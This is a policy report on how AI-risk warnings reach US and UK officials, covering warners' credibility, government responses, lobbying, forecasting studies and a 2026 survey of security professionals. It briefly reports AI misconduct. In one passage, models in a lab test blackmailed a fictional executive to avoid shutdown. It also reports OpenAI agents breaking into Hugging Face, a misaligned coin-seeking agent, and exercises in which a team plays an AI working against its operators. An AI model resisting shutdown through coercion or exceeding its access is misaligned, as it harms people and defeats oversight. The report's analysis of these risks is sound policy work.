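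Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, found it easier to get a hearing. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee that July and later led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for about thirty governments. Amodei gave officials a time frame at the same hearing, warning that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a biological attack. Altman had told senators in May that the government should license the most powerful models.

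Former employees usually reach officials through the press or a congressional committee. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped the requirement. In July 2026 he and his co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that outsiders could check their work.

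| Warner | Usual route to officials | Reason to listen | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers and campaigners** | Books, open letters, requests for meetings | No product to sell | Their careers depend on the danger; they seldom see unreleased systems |
| **Eminent scientists** | Invitations to testify or advise | Deep technical knowledge | Skill at building AI is not skill at forecasting its effects |
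| **Former employees** | The press, then committees | They saw the work, and some gave up money | They saw only part of it, and may bear a grudge |
| **Company heads** | Direct meetings with ministers and presidents | They know what their laboratories have built | They profit from the technology and from favourable rules |
| **Security insiders** | Colleagues and former colleagues | Officials already trust them | They may soften the warning to suit those colleagues |

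### Putting the danger into security terms

The last group has had less publicity than the others, but it argues in terms officials already use. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He started from his readers' existing goal of military superiority, which they valued largely because it deters attacks. But deterrence, he wrote, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". He argued that complex and opaque new technologies will have accidents, and that rivals who copy them will probably spend less on safety. He concluded that officials should expect progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

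Danzig used "loss of control" more broadly than most people who worry about AI. He included laboratory accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions between systems, and his argument did not depend on machines ever pursuing aims of their own. He admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risk. He recommended planning for accidents, designing systems that fail safely, and working with opponents on common safeguards. CNAS records that a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke at the launch, along with staff from DARPA (formerly ARPA) and IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence services. Their participation is good evidence of attention, the first degree of response, but not of anything further. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he was still discussing how the Pentagon's rigid structure leads it to neglect both subjects.

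Jason Matheny brought the concern into government as he moved between jobs. He worked at an Oxford institute that studied human extinction, and was later running IARPA when Danzig's paper came out. He then founded CSET, the Georgetown centre that later published Lohn's paper, advised the Biden White House on technology and national security, and in 2022 became head of RAND, where Willis Ware had worked. By then he had the kind of relationship with officials that Dahl and Meyer both consider important.

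Gladstone AI, a very small company, asked for more than Danzig did. The State Department commissioned a report from it in 2022, and the company interviewed more than 200 people, including government officials and staff of frontier AI companies. The report, published in March 2024, identified two dangers, weapons and loss of control, and recommended making it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The department said the report did not represent the government's views, and no such law followed.

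CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) is a more cautious translation. It begins with a kind of failure familiar to defence officials, a missile battery whose timing error led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991. It then distinguishes unreliability from misalignment, in which a system pursues an aim other than the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right. Earlier testing had not revealed the fault because the program would have behaved the same way whether its aim was to reach the coin or to run right. Making a misaligned system more capable may make it worse, since a weapon that has learned to choose the wrong targets would hit them more often.

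The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends exercises in which a team plays an AI model working against its operators, with the same access to email and code that the real model would have. Security agencies already understand spies and disloyal staff, so the exercises give them a familiar way to consider losing control of an AI when no foreign enemy is involved. CNAS concedes that some of the laboratory evidence comes from contrived situations, such as a test in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down.

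This kind of translation also changes the warning. *Off Target* calls the Pentagon's haste appropriate and presents alignment as a requirement for wider military use of AI. An official can accept both points without slowing anything down. As with the atomic scientists, officials seem to have been more willing to take advice to prepare than advice to hold back, although Gladstone AI also lacked Danzig's standing.

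The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet from May 2026, uses the security formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The formula works well for cyberattacks, in which a hostile state uses AI to find weaknesses faster, but less well for loss of control. This is because the booklet defines threat by "who acts and why" and gives governments and terrorist groups as examples, while loss of control may involve neither.

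Insiders have interests too, though these are usually less direct than a company's. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, paid for *Off Target*. It also provided most of CSET's initial money and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. The foundation's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. CNAS says it keeps full control over what it publishes, and a funder may simply back people who already agree with it. But an official who hears similar advice from CNAS, CSET and RAND should not count it as three independent warnings.

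### What governments did from 2023 to 2025

The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk, published in May 2023, placed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not propose a response. Leaving that out helped several hundred people with different opinions to sign it.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. He used a Korean War law to make companies report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order addressed models that might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control through deception. This brought loss of control into American policy as one of several security dangers. The reporting rule applied to very few companies, and the order did not stop any of them from building models.

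Two days later Britain opened an international meeting at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test such models. In May 2024 a bipartisan group in the U.S. Senate published a roadmap whose introduction mentioned national security and doomsday scenarios. In terms of the five degrees of response, the British and American governments had paid attention, commissioned studies, created offices and provided some money. The American reporting rule was a small step towards restriction.

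Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later his Vice President, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes the line as an example of how the word "safety" had lost its engineering meaning. Vance also advised governments to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

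That same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it was dropping work on bias and free speech, and the institute gained a team on criminal uses of AI. Loss of control remained a concern, though the change could be read as a shift towards misuse. Around the same time, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. That July the institute launched a fund for alignment research. The new name seems to have helped officials keep working on loss of control, the less familiar danger.

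The American institute also survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended research on controlling AI systems. So study of the problem continued after the repeal ended the reporting rule. The officials changed between Biden's order and its repeal, but the evidence about the danger did not change much. This fits Meyer and colleagues' view that political context affects whether a warning persuades.

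### Briefing lawmakers

The fullest account of giving these warnings in person is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. She reports that she and her colleagues met more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Few of the parliamentarians had any staff with time to study AI.

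When she told parliamentarians that "AI poses an extinction risk", they immediately asked "How so?", and she felt she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she began instead with the 2023 statement and its list of signatories. The parliamentarians scanned the names, sometimes with surprise, and then wanted to know why such people were worried. This is a sensible way to get a hearing, but the list can impress a listener without showing whether the signatories are right, and some of its most striking names belong to company heads.

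Some parliamentarians objected that the company heads were talking up AI to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that scientists with no company to promote say the same, as do employees who gave up shares worth millions. Others had assumptions that she discovered only by asking. One told her that a company's board would stop it from developing anything unacceptably dangerous, because "That is what boards are for!"

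About one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign publicly. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counts 125 supporting lawmakers by May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster. The post is by allies of ControlAI, who declare their conflict of interest. About half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met the group signed afterwards. ControlAI had roughly three people working on the British parliament and no contacts there at the start, so earnest outsiders can evidently reach lawmakers if they keep writing to them.

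It is harder to tell how much the signatures mean. The statement first reports what Nobel laureates and company heads have said about extinction, and a lawmaker can agree that they said it without sharing their view. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation. Endorsing that is a stronger commitment, but it does not oblige anyone to vote for a particular bill. Eleven MPs sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which lgonza uses for comparison, had a bill on the government's agenda 18 months after it started, but most MPs already accepted that climate change was a danger.

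Most of these lawmakers are also not the officials who could act. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the technology ministry, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI did brief the Prime Minister's office, and ministers need to meet companies. But hearing mostly from companies is awkward if warnings from company heads deserve less trust.

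ControlAI (2026) reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in Washington, where most of its meetings were with staff. American lawmakers raised similar doubts about companies. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members discussed topics ranging from chatbots handling government data to the end of humanity, and some asked whether the AI companies were good actors. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told them that their constituents were relying on them, not on companies, "to step up and protect them" (SecurityWeek), which is a good answer because it holds even if the companies are honest.

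### Whether a company head's warning is weak evidence

David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI, has made the best-known case for distrust. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic had an agenda and was exaggerating the risk to a level for which there was "simply no evidence". That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage.

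His argument assumes that company heads benefit when officials think AI is very dangerous, and that people who benefit from a claim may make it whether or not it is true. If both assumptions hold, an official learns little when a company head says AI is very dangerous. The claim could still be true, since an honest person with the same interests would say the same thing.

It is unclear how much company heads benefit from warning about AI. A warning that AI may soon be extremely powerful also suggests to investors that the product is worth buying, and helps to recruit staff who want to do important work. But manufacturers rarely promote a product by saying it might kill people, and talk of catastrophe invites lawsuits, frightens the public, and gives politicians who want to stop the work altogether statements to quote. Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced a bill to ban superintelligence,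 noted that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, Common Dreams reports.

Whether AI rules would burden rivals depends on how they are written. A licence that every developer needed would favour companies with large legal departments, and Sacks has a point when he compares testing models before release to a queue at the motor vehicle office. But many proposals exempt small developers. Biden's reporting rule applied only above a very high threshold of computing power, so it would have fallen mainly on the companies that were giving the warnings. Those companies have also disagreed about regulation. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill that applied only to very expensive models, while Anthropic gave it guarded support after amendments.

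A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is better evidence that he means it. In a hypothetical example, an official thinks a company head is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90 per cent of sincere heads and 60 per cent of insincere ones would issue a profitable warning, such a warning raises the chance that the head is sincere to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent. If 50 per cent of sincere heads but only 5 per cent of insincere ones would issue a warning that would lose the company money, that warning raises the chance to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent.

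To warn about AI, Hinton gave up his job and Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth. In September 2026, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. The delay is a substantial sacrifice if safety was the real reason, but companies also postpone share sales when they expect a poor price or a lawsuit.

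People have given up jobs, savings and marriages for predictions that turned out to be wrong, so a warner's sacrifice shows that he is sincere but not that he is right. Officials still have to look at the evidence. AI companies hold much of it, which makes their warnings different from those of outside experts. Officials may have reason to discount the companies' opinions for self-interest, but they can check the companies' test results if they insist on seeing them.

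### Sacks tells the companies to go ahead

Sacks answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September 2026. By then he had left his White House post and was leading the President's council of science advisers. He told them that they already controlled the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) supports him and quotes his post almost in full. In the post, he told them to stop asking for changes to antitrust law, for an approval system and for evaluators to police their competitors. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

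Sacks's challenge is serious because it asks the people giving the warnings to bear the consequences of following their own advice. He also acknowledged that the danger might be real, writing "I don't see what you see in the lab." If the two companies were as far ahead as he believed, each could lose some time and still be ahead.

But a company's refusal to slow down on its own would prove less than he claimed. Common Dreams reports that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, said developers who fear extinction carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. If they are right about their rivals, a company that stops loses its influence without reducing the danger. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep building. Sincere and insincere companies would therefore both keep going, and an official could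 not tell them apart by this test. Officials would learn much about a company's sincerity only if it did slow down, at a real sacrifice.

Slowing down together would remove this difficulty, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. In a post, Sacks told the companies to stop "pretending" that this law stood in their way and wrote that the easiest course was "for you to agree not to build it". Eight days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The lawsuit shows that the legal risk was real, though it does not prove that the companies made an agreement or that such an agreement would be unlawful.

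Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does. He argued that caution was good business after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict liability rules of this kind were due to start in Europe on 9 December 2026. Liability should work fairly well for ordinary accidents, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest.

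If a company worth 1,000 units has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100,000, the public's expected loss is 1,000 units, but the company's is only 10 because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that costs 50 units and halves the chance would save the public 500 and the company 5. A company that considered only its own liability would not buy it, and it would face no liability for extinction because no courts would remain.

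Sacks was also inconsistent about China. In August he said of a plan to test models before release, "China's gonna win if we do this." In September he said he would support a voluntary slowdown, which would give China the same opportunity. He may have thought that companies could reverse a voluntary slowdown more easily than a law, or he may not have expected them to attempt one. President Trump did not share Sacks's openness. The day after Sacks's post, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that Amodei was only pretending to be "a 'perfect little angel'", the Los Angeles Times reports.

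### Eight weeks of argument

Officials who distrust everyone with a stake in AI might hope that well-informed people without one would agree after a proper discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament described earlier, tried this in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were all specialists, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can and often work on AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were specialists.

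The sceptics and the worried participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussion | 25% | 0.10% |
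| The same, afterwards | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

An existential catastrophe here includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics and the worried group hardly changed their figures, and many of the people who did change theirs gave reasons other than the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and they had similar views on whether very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about whether such systems would often develop dangerous aims, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and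 the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group, that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected one of their best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. Another theoretical argument will therefore probably not persuade sceptical officials, but a demonstration might shift their views slightly.

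Readers of the study disagreed about how badly it reflects on the worried group. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Another replied that this was probably true, but that an argument that fails to persuade clever people with good track records is probably not good enough. The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how a typical official would respond to eight weeks of argument, and most officials could not spare the 80 hours.

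An official also cannot easily combine the two estimates. The ordinary average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for figures that differ by large multiples, is about 1.5 per cent. A policy measure with a threshold of 5 per cent would therefore pass using the ordinary average and fail using the geometric mean. Some critics also doubt whether such probabilities should be used at all.

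### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of the warnings fall into at least two camps, which the Federation of American Scientists describes alongside the believers in superintelligence. One camp thinks that AI is overrated and that its present weaknesses will last, a position that has become harder to defend as the systems have improved. The other considers AI an important but "normal" technology. Its best-known advocates are Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objections to extinction probabilities appear earlier in this report.

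They argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as companies, armies and governments can reorganise around it, which took decades with electricity. In their view, this gives people time to notice faults, and nobody has to give a system control of anything important until it has proved reliable. They therefore look for safety in the institutions around a model rather than in the model itself, and they favour making society more resilient over restricting who may build AI. They fear that stopping its spread would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on them.

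Most of what this case recommends would also be useful to officials if the worried group were right. Its weak point is the assumption that people will be careful about what they hand over to AI. Slow adoption protects people only if institutions choose it, and the Pentagon declared in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by CNAS).

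Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object for a different reason. They think the warnings have made the armed forces less safe. In nuclear power, aviation and weapons, engineers show that a particular system in a particular use meets a limit that society has already set. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found risk analysis, proposed that a nuclear plant should never expose anyone to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. He thought technical experts should measure the risk and elected governments should decide how much of it to accept.

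Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have taken over both setting the limits on acceptable risk and testing whether systems meet them. Companies promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. They test models on general tasks rather than for a specific use. They also borrow engineering terms such as "safety case", which means a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for one stated purpose. A military buyer who hears these terms may believe that a product has passed tests nobody has carried out. Talk of an arms race with China, and of machines that might end humanity, makes ordinary failures such as a misidentified target or a stolen data set look minor.

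Their criticism of the tests is convincing, and it does not depend on whether AI might one day escape control. Their account of the cause is less convincing. They show that companies used both kinds of talk while military standards were loosening, but not that fear of extinction caused the loosening. Vance, whom they quote, was dismissing the people who worry about safety, and the Pentagon's strategy calls for moving fast, which most of those people oppose. Rivalry with China seems enough to explain both Vance's remarks and the strategy. Companies that warn of catastrophe while selling models to the armed forces are a better target for criticism, because they can use the same claims about their models' power to frighten some officials and attract others.

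Despite their quarrel, the sceptics and the security insiders also make similar recommendations about testing. Khlaaf and Myers West want the Pentagon to test each AI system for its actual use, against a limit that the developer did not choose. CNAS wants it to test models in realistic military conditions and to stop relying on the developers' word. Officials who followed either recommendation would need to trust company heads less.

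## What US national security professionals believe about AI risk

In the spring and summer of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people, most of them current or former government officials, for their views on AI risk. Many took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. This is evidence against the idea that the government's response has been limited because nobody in national security believes the warnings.

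### Who answered

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST invited 350 people to take a survey and that 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July. Of those 111, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior staff of the National Security Council. IST kept the answers confidential and offered each person $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work.

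Surveys rarely get answers from this many national security professionals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who helped write up the survey, said at its launch that her institute had found them very difficult to reach, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST recruited a convenience sample through its own contacts and the people they suggested, so the respondents do not represent the whole profession. About 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample probably contains too many people who consider AI important. Professionals whose work does not involve AI may have quite different opinions about superintelligence, or none.

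The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped refine the questions. A funder's strong views may influence the choice of questions, but they don't make the answers false.

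About 26 per cent of respondents, or roughly 29 people if everyone answered the question, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10 per cent or more. Another 239 people whom IST invited did not complete the survey. If none of them shared that view, the proportion among everyone invited would be only 8 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, but the survey does not show by how much.

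### What they expected

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US security | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; weak security in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| When AI will match people in all domains | Median 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| When AI will go well beyond people in all domains | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Whether reliable signs would precede human-level AI | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
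| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |
| Speed of AI development or safety | 38% balanced; 32% towards safety; 29% towards speed |

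US national security professionals worried most about misuse, as one would expect from people whose careers have been about adversaries. They also worried about control, often in military terms. When IST asked about AI in the armed forces, 62 per cent said one of their top three risks was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what commanders could follow. This worry is closer to Richard Danzig's broad idea of losing control than to Yudkowsky's, because it doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

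The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. Most respondents thought a catastrophe much less likely, even by 2050, so many of them must have imagined a loss of control that was limited or gradual. One feared that people would no longer understand what they had handed over to AI and would lose the skills to take it back. Estimates of the chance of losing control clustered towards high and low figures, so few were close to the median.

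The probabilities are rough. For each advance in AI, IST asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of its arriving. Nineteen people gave dates in an impossible order, for example with the 10 per cent date later than the 50 per cent one. Two had reversed the order, and the analysts discarded the 10 and 90 per cent dates of the other 17. Given how overconfident Jeffrey Friedman found military officers and officials to be, it would be unwise to base policy on the difference between 20 and 33 per cent. The answers are better evidence that a substantial number of respondents do not consider the danger negligible.

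Some results became more alarming as people repeated them. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, says 33 per cent of respondents expected a loss of control, but half of respondents put the chance at about a third or lower. At the launch, one author called respondents "very confident" that it would happen. Another speaker said 70 per cent thought AI already made biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop. In the full report, 33 per cent thought so and a further 37 per cent expected it within two or three years, and only 25 people had answered that part of the survey. These were probably slips, but an official who later checks the figures may trust the next survey less.

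### The 61 per cent

IST asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35 per cent said less than 1 per cent, 26 per cent would accept 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit. In the most quoted result, 61 per cent put the risk at or above the level they found acceptable. IST hoped to name a "Compton Constant" for AI after Arthur Compton. Even a 1 per cent limit is more than 3,000 times higher than the one attributed to him, though the disaster he was considering would have killed everyone.

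Only 56 people gave a definite answer about both the risk and their limit. The numbers of people below follow from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| Same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both | 55 | – | 50% |

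The 61 per cent is therefore 34 people, or 31 per cent of those who took part. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1 to 5 per cent, so their estimate could be slightly above or below their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one place that "most" respondents believe the risk exceeds their own limit, but only 25 of the 56 clearly did. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, a result of 61 per cent would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 48 to 73 per cent.

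The comparison measures whether respondents think the risk is higher than they would accept, which is different from how worried they are. A respondent who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent but would accept no more than half a per cent counts as over the limit. Someone who puts it at 15 per cent but would tolerate 20 counts as under it, despite being far more worried about what AI may do. Still, 25 people with this background thought their country was running a larger risk than it should.

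### If they believed it, would they act?

A commenter on an online forum has predicted that officials would take drastic action if they put the risk at 25 per cent. By the same reasoning, if governments have not acted drastically, their officials cannot really believe the warnings. It is reasonable to suspect this of anyone who claims to expect disaster and carries on as before.

Belief in a serious risk evidently does not guarantee even a private wish for drastic action. The survey allows a rough test of this, although IST did not publish how many people put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent or more. About 29 people saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe causing ten million deaths. Only 12 per cent of respondents, or about 13 people, wanted to "strongly prioritize" safety over speed. Even if all 13 were among the 29, about 16 people who saw that much risk did not want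 to strongly prioritize safety.

People who assign the same probability to an AI catastrophe can reasonably favour opposite policies. Someone who expects the catastrophe to come from China or a terrorist group may want the United States to develop AI faster to keep ahead of them, while someone who fears losing control of AI may want it to slow down. IST's question about catastrophe covered both dangers, so an answer of 10 per cent does not show which policy a respondent favours.

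The danger also looks smaller to officials who hold their posts only briefly. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly from 2026 to 2050 is about 0.4 per cent a year, or less than 1 per cent during a two-year posting, and an official has more probable crises to deal with in that time. The risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly, since most respondents expected human-level AI by the early 2030s. But few people are rewarded for reducing a danger that will probably arrive after they have left.

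An official may also believe that AI is dangerous but doubt that the US can reduce the danger by acting alone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing ten million lives, an expected loss of one million. A US halt to AI development that removed half the risk would save 500,000 lives on average. If rivals carried on and the halt removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would save 10,000. That might be too few to justify stopping an industry, at least for someone who expects AI to save many lives through medicine, but it would be more than enough to justify a small planning staff. Doubts about rivals can therefore explain why officials hesitate to support a halt, but they are a much weaker explanation for the lack of a plan.

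### What officials think and what their departments say

A department's head sets its official position, but staff can privately disagree with it for years. Nearly half the respondents with government experience had worked at the Defense Department. The department's official strategy already put speed ahead of perfect alignment, and in June 2026 the president directed it in a memorandum to rewrite its rules on autonomous weapons and to supply frontier models to troops and intelligence analysts faster. Serving officers have to carry this out even if they privately expect a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while former officers don't have to but cannot change it. IST published no separate results for respondents still in government.

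Opinion and policy agree on nuclear weapons. About 96 per cent of respondents said only people should decide to use them. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The survey came out later, so it did not prompt the committee's decision. The rule is precise and matches existing American policy, so senators could adopt it without requiring anyone to give anything up. Only 10 per cent of respondents would prioritise building AI that is both general in purpose and highly autonomous. Acting on that opinion would require much greater sacrifices, since this is roughly what the frontier AI companies are trying to build.

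Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents were clear that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a sign of lost control. This is the report's most important claim for anyone who gives warnings, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the percentages. It comes from optional comments, which the researchers sorted with the help of a language model and then read themselves. They do not say how many people made the point. One comment they quote complains of few laws or guidelines for "use", which is a different problem from having no way to act on a sign of lost control.

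The structured answers support a more general version of this claim. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents chose speed of response as one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The CIA's chain of warning breaks here after people believe the warning, so a procedure for using evidence would help more than further evidence.

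### Congress looks back at 2001

The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, stated its own position in a report on 31 August 2026, just before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Members approved the report by voice vote at the Pennsylvania memorial to one of the hijacked flights, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). The committee describes the report as the result of a year's work by both parties.

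The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) applies the commission's phrase about a failure of imagination to the present. Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had told members that AI was a similar kind of challenge, because it was advancing faster than institutions could adapt and private companies held the most important information about it. The committee agreed that policymakers had to move faster. It warned that the next such attack might look nothing like the last, and urged the country to act before one happened.

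The committee describes the dangers of AI as misuse. Terrorists might use a language model to help build a biological weapon, and hostile states might use AI for cyberattacks and propaganda. The committee doubts that the companies' safeguards can fully prevent this. In its recommendation on "Black Swan" risks (rare, severe surprises), it does not mention AI systems acting against their operators' intentions, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face seven weeks earlier.

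In that recommendation, the eleventh of twenty, the committee says there is "no single approach" and that the agencies and policymakers must "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also says the agencies must adopt advanced AI faster themselves, with rigorous testing, human oversight and protection for civil liberties. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* quotes both points together and finds no specific measure that would prevent an AI disaster.

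This criticism is fair to the first half, which names no office, sum of money or date. The committee was more exact elsewhere. It asked the government's personnel office to create a career path in counterintelligence, and said that members of Congress should repeat their security training every two years, with each new Congress. Its twentieth recommendation, on adoption, names the organisations that should receive more money to find and use new technology. Of the five degrees of response, the committee reached attention on preventing misuse and asked for money on adopting AI.

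The committee's position is partly defensible, because it oversees intelligence agencies and has much more say over the tools they buy than over what AI companies may build. An agency that understands AI might also notice sooner when an enemy uses it. But adopting AI faster does little by itself to stop a terrorist from misusing a commercial model, and it would create more places where a loss of control could do harm.

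Some members may worry about loss of control even though the report does not mention it. Some members of the House had discussed the end of humanity at a roundtable in April. The report contains what both parties could agree to sign, whereas a confidential survey records individual views without requiring agreement. The report is therefore better evidence of what Congress will do next.

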